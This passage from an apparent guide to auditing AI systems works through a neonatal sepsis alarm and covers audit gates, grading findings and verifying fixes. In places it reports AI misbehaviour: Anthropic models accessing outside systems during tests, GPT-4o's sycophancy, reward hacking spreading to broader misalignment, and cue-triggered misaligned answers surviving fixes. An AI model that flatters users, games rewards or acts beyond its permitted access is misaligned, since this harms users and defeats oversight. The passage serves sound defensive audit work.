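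| Requirement | The system must remain reliable after procedures that disturb an infant's vital signs |
| Status | Open. The alarm stays hidden from clinicians |
| Owner | Lead data scientist |

The requirement needs a testable criterion, such as "In a replay of whole hospital stays, false alarms are at most 1.5 times as frequent in the 12 hours after an eye examination as at other times." As with the limit of three alarms a day, the developers could meet this criterion by silencing the alarm, so a second criterion should require the model to catch as large a share of sepsis cases during those 12 hours as at other times. There will be few such cases, so the auditor may have to record the evidence as insufficient for a long time.

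The team should also look for other hazards with the same cause. If an eye examination causes the model to make errors, vaccinations, minor operations or a move to another cot might do so too. A team that searched only for the symptom, such as other days with too many alarms, would miss a procedure that happens at irregular times.

A search for missed effects can itself be too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four disclosed cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had told its models that they had no internet access during these tests, but a configuration error had connected them. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had left out, where the models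 also turned out to have internet access. The first search depended on people knowing which tests were connected, and they had already been wrong about that when they ran the tests.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of a connection and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. AISI has also looked back through about 40,000 earlier test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The sepsis team has far less to read, but it could make the same mistake by checking only the procedures that appear in the ward's database. Some things that upset a preterm infant, such as a noisy night or a difficult change of feeding tube, may not be in any record, so the team will have to ask the nurses about them.

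## Scheduling audits through the build

An audit schedule specifies in advance which criteria must be checked at each stage of the build, who may stop the work if one is not met, and which later changes invalidate an audit result.

### The five stages of SMACTR

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR for a company's own audit team to use before launch. The letters stand for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record from the project.

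| Stage | Auditors produce | Product team produces | FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | An ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact | The product requirements and the principles the company has promised to follow | Not started |
| Mapping | A map of the people involved and notes from interviews with them | Existing design records | Auditors begin it and rank the risks |
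| Artifact collection | A checklist of the documents that should exist | A model card (the model's purpose and its performance for different groups) and a datasheet (the origin and contents of the data) | No change |
| Testing | Results of tests meant to make the system fail, and a chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Nothing new | Auditors update it with the results |
| Reflection | A final risk analysis and a summary report | A plan for reducing the risks, written with the auditors | Auditors complete it |

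The auditors start the FMEA before they test anything because they use its ranking to decide what to test first. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or make the product team write them late. But auditors who write a datasheet end up judging their own work, and a datasheet written in the last month of a project relies on what people remember.

The two client projects that Raji and colleagues invented end differently. For the photo booth, the company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer chooses it, and explain how the booth stores photographs. It could then approve the product. The child-abuse screening tool may stall or be cancelled, because the company first has to ask whether anyone should build it and whether this team could carry out the safeguards. Because Raji and colleagues wrote both the cases and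 their endings, the examples illustrate how the procedure could lead to a refusal, but they are not evidence that a company with a paying client would accept one.

The smile example describes CelebA, the celebrity photograph dataset used for the detector, as 85.8% darker-skinned, which is almost certainly the wrong way round. The proposed remedy is to add people from underrepresented groups, so an engineer who trusted that figure would add more light-skinned faces. An auditor could catch the mistake by counting lighter- and darker-skinned faces in a sample of a few hundred photographs.

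SMACTR sets the order of an audit's stages but doesn't tie them to the build. A team could go through all five stages in the month before launch, when the data and most of the design are already fixed. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how similar a model's performance across groups must be to be acceptable, so the thresholds have to come from elsewhere.

### SMACTR on a real system

Published reports of SMACTR in use seem to be scarce. In the clearest use on a real system, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied a modified version to a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays (*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, 2022). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) studies the social network's partly published code and presents its method as a complement to SMACTR, which needs the company's cooperation.

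The model had beaten five radiologists on 400 X-rays from an Adelaide hospital. The researchers then carried out an FMEA, compared results across patient groups and fracture types, and had a radiologist review every error. The model was wrong in 2.5% of all cases, but in three of the six with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily have seen. Oakden-Rayner says in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) that these risks "were only detected via audit".

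Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate from 12% to 88%, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe this part of the work as exploratory. An ordinary test on X-rays from Stanford revealed the problem that would have done the most damage. With the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the model caught 95.5% of fractures in Adelaide but only 75% at Stanford, which would have made it unusable there. A much lower threshold brought detection at Stanford back up to about 97%, but it also caused false alarms for 12% of the healthy hips.

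All of this happened after the model was finished, which limited what anyone could do about it. The records did not include race or ethnicity, so the researchers couldn't compare those groups, and the dataset did not identify the X-ray machines. If someone had asked for this information while the team was collecting data, they might have got it.

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, turn the same approach into a general procedure for medicine that ends with a planned re-audit. They divide the tasks between developers, who can retrain a model or change its threshold, and hospitals, which can only supervise it more closely, restrict it or stop using it. They consider access to the complete training data a low priority, because errors on training data reveal little about errors in use. That is sensible for a hospital buying a finished product, but it would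 be a mistake during a build, because a variable that gives away the doctor's suspicion would be in those data.

### Gates and exceptions

The schedule below puts a gate at the end of each stage of the build. Work may not pass a gate until named criteria are met or somebody approves an exception. The schedule is illustrative, but several kinds of evidence in it come from *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which lists what auditors would need to see in each phase of a large model's life.

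| Stage | Criteria due | Evidence to create during the work | Who may stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team has listed losses, intended users and forbidden uses | The hazard analysis, and minutes that include objections | Project sponsor |
| Data | Each dataset has a known source and a lawful use, and outside experts have reviewed the variables | Records of each dataset's origin and of what the filters removed | Head of data |
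| Training | Pass marks are fixed and the final test set is sealed | A log of every training run and code change | Lead developer |
| Later training that shapes behaviour | Someone has examined what each new reward could encourage, and the combined model passes | Every version of the raters' guidance | Head of model behaviour |
| Integration | Safeguards work on the equipment people will use | Test recordings and software logs | Product engineer |
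| Use inside the company | Access is limited and someone can halt the model | Access lists and records of shutdown drills | Head of security |
| Release | Every earlier gate has a pass or a valid exception, and the released model is the audited one | Full red-team results and a digital fingerprint of the model file | Named senior executive |
| Updates | The team has listed the findings that the change cancels, and renewed them | A record of the change and the new results | Safety officer |

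The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so the auditor can check in seconds whether the company released the audited version.

Teams should collect evidence as they go, because much of it disappears. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company deleted its conversation logs on the normal schedule before anyone could investigate an incident. Even when records survive, nobody can tell later when a pass mark was set unless someone dated it.

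The people in the last column need the authority to stop work without asking whoever owns the deadline. The auditor's job is to report when a criterion has failed or the evidence hasn't arrived. The gate should stay shut in both cases, because otherwise a team could pass it by handing in its documents late. In fairness to the team, the auditor needs a deadline too, perhaps five working days from receiving complete evidence.

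An exception should be in writing before work continues. It should name the criterion, the actual result, the harm that could follow, the temporary safeguard, the person who accepts the remaining risk, and the date the exception ends. If the hazard could kill somebody, the person accepting the risk should be more senior than the gate's owner. It also helps to count exceptions, because three in a row for one criterion mean that either the pass mark is wrong or the gate has no real effect. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision. If there are none, the company may simply have had good results, but the auditor should check.

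### The gate before internal use

Employees of an AI company may work with a new model for months before the public sees it, and the model may write code for the company's own systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, outside assurance mostly doesn't cover the risks of this period.

It is hard to say when internal use begins. A researcher tries the model on Monday, and by Friday an agent built on it is editing the training software. The gate therefore needs a definite trigger, such as the first time the model can change anything outside its test environment. The criteria might be:

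- A written list sets out which systems the model may read and which it may change, and a test confirms that it can't reach others.
- In a drill, the person on duty halts all of the model's tasks within one minute.
- Monitoring records the model's actions from the first hour, and a named person reads the alerts.
- The company has tested this version for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that passing one audit is not enough to justify unlimited access. It is safer to expand access in steps. For example, a developer could start with twenty employees whose agents can read files but not alter them, then add more people and permissions after a few weeks without trouble.

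### The schedule for the sepsis system

Shadow mode is the sepsis project's closest equivalent to internal use, because the model already runs on data from real infants. The six criteria and the ones the team added later fit into four gates.

| Gate | Criteria due | Who may stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1: no variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion | Head of the data team |
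| Before shadow mode | 2: at least 60% of cases caught early, with at most three alarms a day. The software refuses infants born after 32 weeks | Lead data scientist |
| Before clinicians see alarms | 3: at least 20% of alarms are right. 4: no scores from old readings. 5: clinicians still examine infants when no alarm sounds. Also the results for each group of infants, a visible alarm, and reliability after eye examinations | Accountable hospital manager, advised by the lead neonatologist |
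| Before each new version goes into use | 6: a full set of results for that version | Clinical safety officer |

The model would fail at the second gate with its published result of 47%. An exception would be reasonable, because shadow mode is the best way to learn more and hidden alarms can't lead to an unnecessary blood test. The exception might read: "Criterion 2 requires 60% and the result was 47%. The model may run in shadow mode while its scores stay hidden from the ward. The lead neonatologist accepts the remaining risk. This exception ends after 12 months, or as soon as anyone proposes to show alarms to clinicians."

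A small risk remains. A researcher could open the log and see a very high score for an infant whom nobody is treating. If the researcher calls the ward, the infant may benefit, but the model will have influenced the diagnosis, which compromises the results for criterion 3. The team has to decide how to handle this before it starts. One option is to hide each infant's scores from the researchers until the infant has gone home.

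Shadow mode will also take a long time. If an improved model caught 60% of the ward's 24 or so yearly cases with one alarm each, it would produce about 14 correct alarms a year. If 20% of all alarms were correct, the log would contain about 72 alarms in total. After three months there would be about 18 alarms, three or four of them correct, and if one more happened to be correct, the share of correct alarms would rise by over five percentage points. The team should plan for at least a year, though reading the log might take the auditor two days.

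### Automatic checks, event reviews and periodic reviews

Gates cover the planned steps, but much can change between them. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check to match how fast its subject changes.

| When | Sepsis system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, on every change | Cut the monitor feed in a simulation, replay a standard set of hospital stays, compare the fingerprint | Run a standard set of conversations, check the model's permissions, look for unusual patterns of use |
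| After an event | Retraining, new monitors, a new rule about alarms, a late diagnosis | New data or rewards, a new tool such as email, a serious incident, an unexpected jump in ability |
| Once or twice a year | Are the exceptions still valid, and do the criteria's owners still work here? | Do the gates, security and incident response work as described? |

Automatic checks are easy to repeat, but they can't replace the sealed test set, because developers see their results every day. The checks can also break without anyone noticing. Gomez and colleagues mention the worry of an infinite regress, in which every automatic auditor needs another. A modest precaution is to introduce a known fault once a month and see whether the check catches it.

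An event should lead first to a restriction and then to a review, because Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid, limited review takes six to eight weeks. If an infant with sepsis has gone untreated because the screen was showing old readings, the ward should switch the alarm off the same day. Near misses should also count as events, since they provide the same information without the injury.

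The periodic review should cover the audit plan. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people using its model still directed the operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An auditor following a plan from January could have spent the autumn on the wrong risk. The professional standards for internal auditors require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and Gomez and colleagues also recommend revising the plan during the year.

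### How quickly findings go out of date

Gomez and colleagues rate three kinds of audit by how quickly the findings lose value and how much the audit delays a release.

| Subject of the audit | Loss of value | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|
| The model, such as its dangerous abilities and its refusals | Fast | High |
| The systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Medium |
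| Governance, such as who may approve a release | Slow | Low |

These ratings rest on judgement rather than measured delays, but the reasoning is plausible. People keep inventing new ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a company rarely changes who can approve a release. The findings that expire first are also the most disruptive to renew. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would go unaudited between annual audits.

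Governance findings go out of date slowly, but they can be wrong from the start. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had left known weaknesses unpatched. A review of its policies could have stayed current for years without revealing those weaknesses.

Fixed expiry dates are a crude solution, since a finding can become worthless the day after the audit or remain good for years. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to let findings lapse with their conditions is more precise. A material change, for example to a model's safety settings, automatically downgrades the conclusion until someone has reviewed it. Certification in information security and aviation already works in a similar way. For the sepsis system, the auditor could prepare a list like this:

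| Change | Findings that lapse | Findings that stand |
|---|---|---|
| The ward buys new monitors | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| The team adds a third vital sign and retrains | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5, if the display stays the same |
| Managers require doctors to act on every alarm | 5, and the pass mark for 3 needs another look | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Half the clinicians on the ward leave within a year | 5 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

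A lapsed finding means "not known" rather than "failed", so the ward may be able to keep using the alarm under closer supervision while the auditor repeats the work.

It is difficult to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this for large models, whose behaviour can shift gradually. If every small edit invalidated all earlier audit findings, none would last a week. But a generous limit allows performance to decline slowly. If an update may lower early detection by two percentage points without a review, five updates can lower it by ten. The team should therefore compare each new version with the last audited one, not just with its predecessor.

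### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks before release did not stop the update.

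OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

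The new version then went through the usual checks and generally did well on prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

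OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy explicitly. That could have served as a criterion, but nobody had attached a measure to it or made release depend on it. The managers had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and they went with the test results, which OpenAI calls "the wrong call".

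The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. A model that learned to please people at the expense of helping them would do well in both the training and the test. An auditor could have noticed this before training began by comparing the new reward with the planned tests.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It began fully restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. A more gradual release would have exposed fewer of them, but it wouldn't have revealed the fault sooner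 if OpenAI had monitored the same ratings.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to offer some users an optional early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates as well as large ones. The promise about impressions is the most valuable, because it covers faults for which nobody has written a test. As published, it doesn't specify who can block a launch or how many testers must raise concerns. A criterion could be: "Any tester may place a hold. The launch goes ahead only after a named executive answers the concern in writing."

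The missing test could have been fairly simple. Testers might write 500 conversations in which a user describes a bad plan, and require the new version to endorse the plan no more often than the last audited version did, and in no more than a fixed share of cases. The test could run automatically on every candidate. It would also have to run on the combined model, since each change had seemed fine on its own.

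OpenAI's account is candid but incomplete. It gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

### Whether audits are too slow

AI developers often release several versions in the time a traditional audit takes, so the objection that audits can't keep up needs an answer. Firm evidence on delay is hard to find. Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan allows 100 days of auditors' work to review a model's hacking ability and 80 to review incident response. A team of five could do the first in four weeks, but these figures are planning examples, not records of real audits. A rapid review of six to eight weeks would take up 38% to 51% of the 110 days between releases.

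Not all of the time an audit takes has to delay the release. Auditors can examine the data while engineers prepare the training run, and they can review governance at any time. The US Air Force spent one to two weeks on a hazard analysis of an AI-flown aircraft, which suggests that this step can also be quick. Many frontier developers already have outsiders test their models before release, so some of the arrangements that audits need are already in place.

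Interviews, requests for documents and follow-up questions take up engineers' time as well as auditors'. Gomez and colleagues regard this burden as one of the main limits on how often a company can audit the same team. The engineers who know most about safety will get most of the questions. Auditors can reduce the burden by using records that software collects automatically and by not asking several people for the same document.

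Skipping a check can also cause delays. OpenAI took about five days to release and then fully withdraw the GPT-4o update, and it still had to investigate, write new tests and repair its process. Spending a few days on a sycophancy test would probably have been worthwhile, but this is one case, and nobody publishes accounts of launches where an extra check would have found nothing.

The objection is partly right for models that change every few days before release. Gomez and colleagues concede that fully auditing each version may not be feasible. A company can still limit what an unaudited version may do and how many people it reaches, then widen access as results come in. This lets the work continue, but it is suitable only for harms that appear early and that the company can undo. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't start with 1% of users and recall the files later,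 so the full review has to come first, however long it takes.

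## From audit finding to verified fix

The exception that let the sepsis model into shadow mode lasts for 12 months at most. Before it expires, the developers have to raise early detection from 47% to at least 60%, and the auditor has to check whether they have. Medical device makers follow a standard sequence for fixing a fault and checking the fix, known as corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which GMP News' *New CAPA Guidance Published* summarises. The team investigates the fault, identifies its root cause, chooses an action, verifies it, carries it out and then determines whether it worked. The last step is easy to skip because the fix is already in place and the team has turned to other work. The sequence comes from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a body of regulators and manufacturers, whose final guidance, *Quality management system* (2010), is not binding.

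### Grading the finding

A finding's grade shows how urgently somebody has to act on it. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which lets regulators in several countries use the same audit, grades findings from 1 to 5. Under MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), the auditor works out the grade by adding up points for four questions.

| Question | Points |
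|---|---|
| Does the failed requirement affect the safety or performance of the device directly, or only indirectly? | 3 if directly, 1 if indirectly |
| Did a recent audit find the same fault? | 1 if yes |
| Did the company have no written procedure and also fail to do the work properly? | 1 if yes |
| Did the company release a faulty device? | 1 if yes |

The total can reach 6, but the highest grade is 5. A manufacturer that skips a yearly check required only by its own procedure starts at 1 if nothing has changed and safety is not in question. One that skips the quarterly radiation checks that keep its products sterile starts at 3. By the same reasoning, the finding about the sepsis model's 47% would get a 3, and a missing date on a training record would get a 1. If the model failed criterion 2 again at the next audit, that finding would get a 4.

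These grades depend on which requirement failed and how, but hardly on how much harm could follow. A direct fault that could kill an infant and one that could waste a nurse's time may both get a 3. The auditor should write the severity from the hazard analysis next to the grade. During a build, the last question rarely adds a point, since nobody has released the system yet, so a 3 before launch may deserve as much attention as a 4 afterwards.

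Under MDSAP, a later repair doesn't change a finding's grade, though the company can appeal. This is a good rule for AI audits too, because otherwise a team could get a 4 lowered to a 2 by promising to retrain the model. The record stays open until somebody verifies that the repair works.

A finding should state the exact requirement and how the team failed to meet it, with evidence that another person could trace. For example, it might say, "Criterion 2 requires a warning in at least 60% of cases before doctors suspect sepsis. In the replay that the lead data scientist ran on 4 March, version 1.3 gave this early warning in 47 of 100 cases." A vague finding such as "Detection is disappointing" would not tell the developers what to repair.

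### Tracing the cause

Rismani and colleagues trace a harmful misdiagnosis to one of three causes. The training data may lack a condition that occurs on the ward, the model may have learned badly, or the clinician may not understand the alert. They add that a harm can need two causes at once, such as a gap in the data and a doctor's misunderstanding, in which case examining one component alone won't reveal the harm.

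Clinicians can't have caused the 47%, because they never see the alarms in shadow mode. That leaves the data and the model. Heart rate and oxygen saturation may not contain enough information, or the developers may have tuned the model for overall accuracy in a way that weakened early detection, which is one of the loss scenarios in the published analysis.

The team can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it retunes the model for early detection with the same two vital signs, and the model catches 49 cases with a similar number of false alarms. When the team adds breathing rate instead, the model catches far more. This suggests that the problem was the data. If so, the newly caught infants should mostly be ones whose breathing changed early, which the auditor can check. If their breathing was normal, something else caused the improvement, perhaps a mistake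 in how the team prepared the new data.

### The order of preference among fixes

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks possible fixes. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings, instructions and training. For AI, it helps to split the first option into removing the hazard and redesigning the system to make the hazard less likely, because removal is more reliable.

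| Fix | AI example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A coding agent works on a computer that holds no passwords, so it can't leak any | Somebody later copies a password onto the computer |
| Change the design | Developers stop rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings, which encourage flattery | Another reward encourages flattery too |
| Add a safeguard | A filter checks an image generator's pictures before the user sees them | The filter fails to recognise a harmful picture |
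| Warn and train | A hospital teaches clinicians that a silent alarm doesn't rule out sepsis | A tired doctor forgets |

Fixes lower in the table usually depend on someone or something working correctly every time. They also tend to be the quickest to make, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to start at the bottom. The auditor should ask why the team rejected each option above the one it chose. If the team didn't have time, that is a reason to delay the launch, but it doesn't show that a warning is enough.

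An instruction in a language model's prompt also belongs near the bottom, because the model may not follow it. Mythos 5 sometimes failed to follow such an instruction in the replays of the July 2026 incident.

BSI counts alarms as protective measures, so the whole sepsis system belongs in the third row. The alarm can't prevent an infection. Stopping more infections through better hospital hygiene, for instance, would rank above any improvement to the model.

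### Lowering the alarm threshold

The easiest way to catch more sepsis cases is to lower the score that triggers the alarm. This also triggers it for more healthy infants, so criterion 2 (at least 60% of cases caught early) and criterion 3 (at least 20% of alarms correct) have to be retested together.

Suppose the team replays about four years of hospital stays, in which 100 infants had sepsis (these figures are invented). Each infant caught early counts as one correct alarm.

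| Model | Threshold | Cases caught early | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vital signs | 0.80 | 47 | 141 | 25% | Fails criterion 2 |
| Two vital signs | 0.70 | 54 | 216 | 20% | Fails criterion 2 |
| Two vital signs | 0.60 | 61 | 427 | 12.5% | Fails criterion 3 |
| Breathing rate added | 0.60 | 71 | 249 | 22% | Meets both |

A team that retested only criterion 2 would lower the threshold to 0.60 and report success. But lowering it from 0.80 to 0.60 catches 14 more infants and adds 286 false alarms, or about 20 for each extra infant. The limit of three alarms a day wouldn't prevent this, because even 488 alarms in four years is only about one every three days.

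One early warning might be worth twenty unnecessary checks. If the doctors think so, they can argue that the 20% mark is too strict, and they may be right. The mark is there because clinicians stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong, so the doctors would need some evidence that staff will keep responding when only one alarm in eight is right. The accountable manager would have to approve the new mark in writing before the next test.

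Another possibility is to vary the threshold by infant. Rismani and colleagues partly attribute alarm fatigue to systems that lack adaptive thresholds or awareness of context. The alarm could, for example, be more sensitive for the most premature babies. Older babies might then get fewer early warnings, which the overall figure of 60% could easily hide.

In this example the team chooses to add breathing rate. Before retraining, it writes down what the change could break:

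- Breathing sensors may come loose during feeding, so the software could again calculate scores from old readings. This affects criterion 4.
- Staff may record breathing more carefully when they are already worried about an infant. The new variable would then reveal their suspicion, which is what criterion 1 is meant to prevent.
- Eye examinations may disturb breathing as well as heart rate, so the number of false alarms afterwards could rise.

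Criteria 1 to 4 need new results, as do the checks on eye examinations and on each group of infants. The existing result for criterion 5 can stand because clinicians will see the same display.

The team used the table only to choose the fix. To decide whether to accept it, the auditor opens a sealed set of records with another 100 sepsis cases, and the team runs the new model once at a threshold of 0.60. It catches 66 cases and gives 248 false alarms, so 21% of its alarms are correct. These results are slightly worse than those in the table, as expected, because the team chose the model and threshold after seeing how they did on the earlier records.

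Both results narrowly exceed their thresholds. A model with a true detection rate of exactly 60% would catch 66 or more cases about 13% of the time, and the true share of correct alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 26%. If the other checks succeed, it would be reasonable to record criterion 2 as met with little margin, end the exception, and keep the alarms hidden for another year. Criterion 3 requires a log from shadow mode, and the replay results are only a prediction of that log. If 15% of the alarms in the log are correct, the fix has failed on the ward even though it worked in the replay.

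### How a fix can hide a problem

If the team had switched the alarm off for 12 hours after each eye examination, the false alarms would have disappeared from the log, but the model still could not have distinguished a stressful examination from an infection.

In general, a test samples only some of the situations in which people will use a system. A fix can change the system's behaviour in the tested situations and leave the cause active in others. If a share *q* of real cases contains some trigger, and the system misbehaves in a share *m* of those cases but nowhere else, then

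overall rate of misbehaviour = *q* × *m*

A test that doesn't include the trigger will give a rate of zero, whatever *m* is.

Anthropic has met this problem in training its own models. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that when a model learned to cheat on training tasks, the cheating could lead to much wider misbehaviour. They used reinforcement learning like that used for Anthropic's products, in which a model can sometimes earn a reward without doing the task properly. Further training on human ratings left one model misaligned in some contexts but not in others. A different fix, inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. Developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that cheating on a coding task need not teach it that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules.

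In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how complete such fixes are. They built on an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They trained models on harmful examples, applied a fix, and asked eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They then asked the same questions with a cue from the harmful examples added.

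| Fix | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 8.7% on a question that mentions a fishing trip |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the prompt asks for the answer in a code template |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Close to 0% | 0.41% with the same code template |
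| Have the user request the insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Close to 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions preparing a class |

If 5% of a product's users wrote prompts like the code template, the model in the second row would give misaligned answers to about 1.1% of all requests, and a standard test would barely detect the problem. The third fix came much closer to working, but it still left some misaligned answers to these prompts, while the original GPT-4o gave none. An auditor who ran 59 tests with the code template after this fix would have a 78% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, and would need about 730 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

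Inoculation prompting had stranger results in an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. They first trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the same unusual format as the 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because that instruction shared enough words with the original to act as a cue.

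Unlike the models in most of these experiments, Anthropic's models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning first, both of which might help. Dubiński and colleagues tested both on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the original training instruction led to misaligned answers in 11.6% of cases, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Instructions similar or opposite to it no longer had any effect. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning reduced the problem without eliminating it.

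These are small, artificial experiments that trained models on fixed examples, so the percentages are weak evidence about any product. The effect also varied a lot between models, and with the teaching request GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. All three kinds of fix usually reduced misbehaviour, and a developer could sensibly use any of them. But a clean result on the standard questions was poor evidence that the fix had removed the cause.

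### What to ask for in a retest

The auditor needs tests that nobody used to make the fix. Someone who hasn't seen the developers' examples should write them after the developers have finished. Otherwise, the fix may pass the tests without solving the problem.

Some of these tests should resemble the faulty training examples in topic, format or wording. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had built the training data. An auditor of a commercial model would have to ask the developer for samples of the data, along with any special instructions used in training. The tests should include those instructions word for word, as well as harmless versions of them and instructions that say the opposite.

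Developers should explain what caused the fault and why the fix would stop it, then run an experiment that could prove them wrong. If they blame a batch of insecure code, they can train one version with that batch and another without it, keeping everything else the same. If both versions show the fault, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. For the largest models, a second full training run may be too expensive, so developers may have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of training. The finding should record that this evidence is weaker.

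BSI separates checking whether the team has put the fix in place from checking whether the fix works. A screenshot of a new filter in the settings can show that the filter is in place, but not that it works.

### Accepting or refusing the remaining risk

After the retest, somebody has to judge the residual risk against the same standard as before. In the sepsis example, 34% of cases still get no early alarm, which is about eight infants a year on a ward with 24 cases a year. If clinicians examine the infant anyway in 95% of these cases, false reassurance will delay treatment about once every two and a half years. In return, about 16 infants a year get an early warning.

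That looks like a good trade-off, but the accountable hospital manager should make the decision and sign off for a limited period, such as a year. The manager must also check whether a practicable fix remains. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can weigh benefits against an unacceptable risk only after concluding that reducing the risk further isn't practicable.

If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. The hospital might switch the alarm off for infants born before 26 weeks because it has very few test cases for them. This would protect them from a badly tested alarm, but they may be the infants who most need an early warning, so the restriction should come with a plan to collect the missing evidence.

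### When to delay or cancel

The team should delay the launch when a serious criterion has failed or has not been tested, and there is a realistic way to fix the failure or run the test. The team should write down what result would end the delay. A date alone is not enough, because when it arrives the pressure to launch will be higher and the evidence may be no better.

Cancelling development is right when the risk remains unacceptable after every practicable fix and restriction, and the benefits don't outweigh it. BSI says that in this case "development must be abandoned". Cancelling can also be right when nobody can find out how large the risk is. If a dangerous behaviour keeps returning in new situations after several fixes, and its cause is still unknown, another clean test shouldn't persuade anyone that the behaviour is gone.

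Before a finding arrives, someone must already have the authority to make these decisions. Raji and colleagues note that audit results can be ambiguous, so auditors need to identify the people who can act on them. Stopping a system should require fewer people than launching it. In the hospital, either the lead neonatologist or the clinical safety officer could switch off the alarm alone, but switching it back on would require both of them and the accountable manager. At an AI company, a named executive outside the product team could have the power to stop a release, and only the board could overrule that decision, giving its reasons in writing. None of this works if the person loses their bonus for stopping a launch.

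OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because of evidence about the model's behaviour. It first introduced a new system prompt, the weakest type of fix, and then restored the earlier version, which removed the hazard. Starting with the prompt was sensible because it reduced the harm while the company prepared the better fix, but stopping there would have been a mistake. A short delay before launch to look into the testers' unease might have spared users the faulty version.

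Whatever the decision, the record should allow a stranger to reconstruct it. US law already requires medical-device makers to keep a design history file, which Raji and colleagues describe as an accurate account of the product and its development, with a hazard analysis that the makers update as they discover new risks. For an AI system, the entry for a serious finding should contain:

- the finding, its grade and the exact version of the system
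- the suspected cause, with the evidence for and against it
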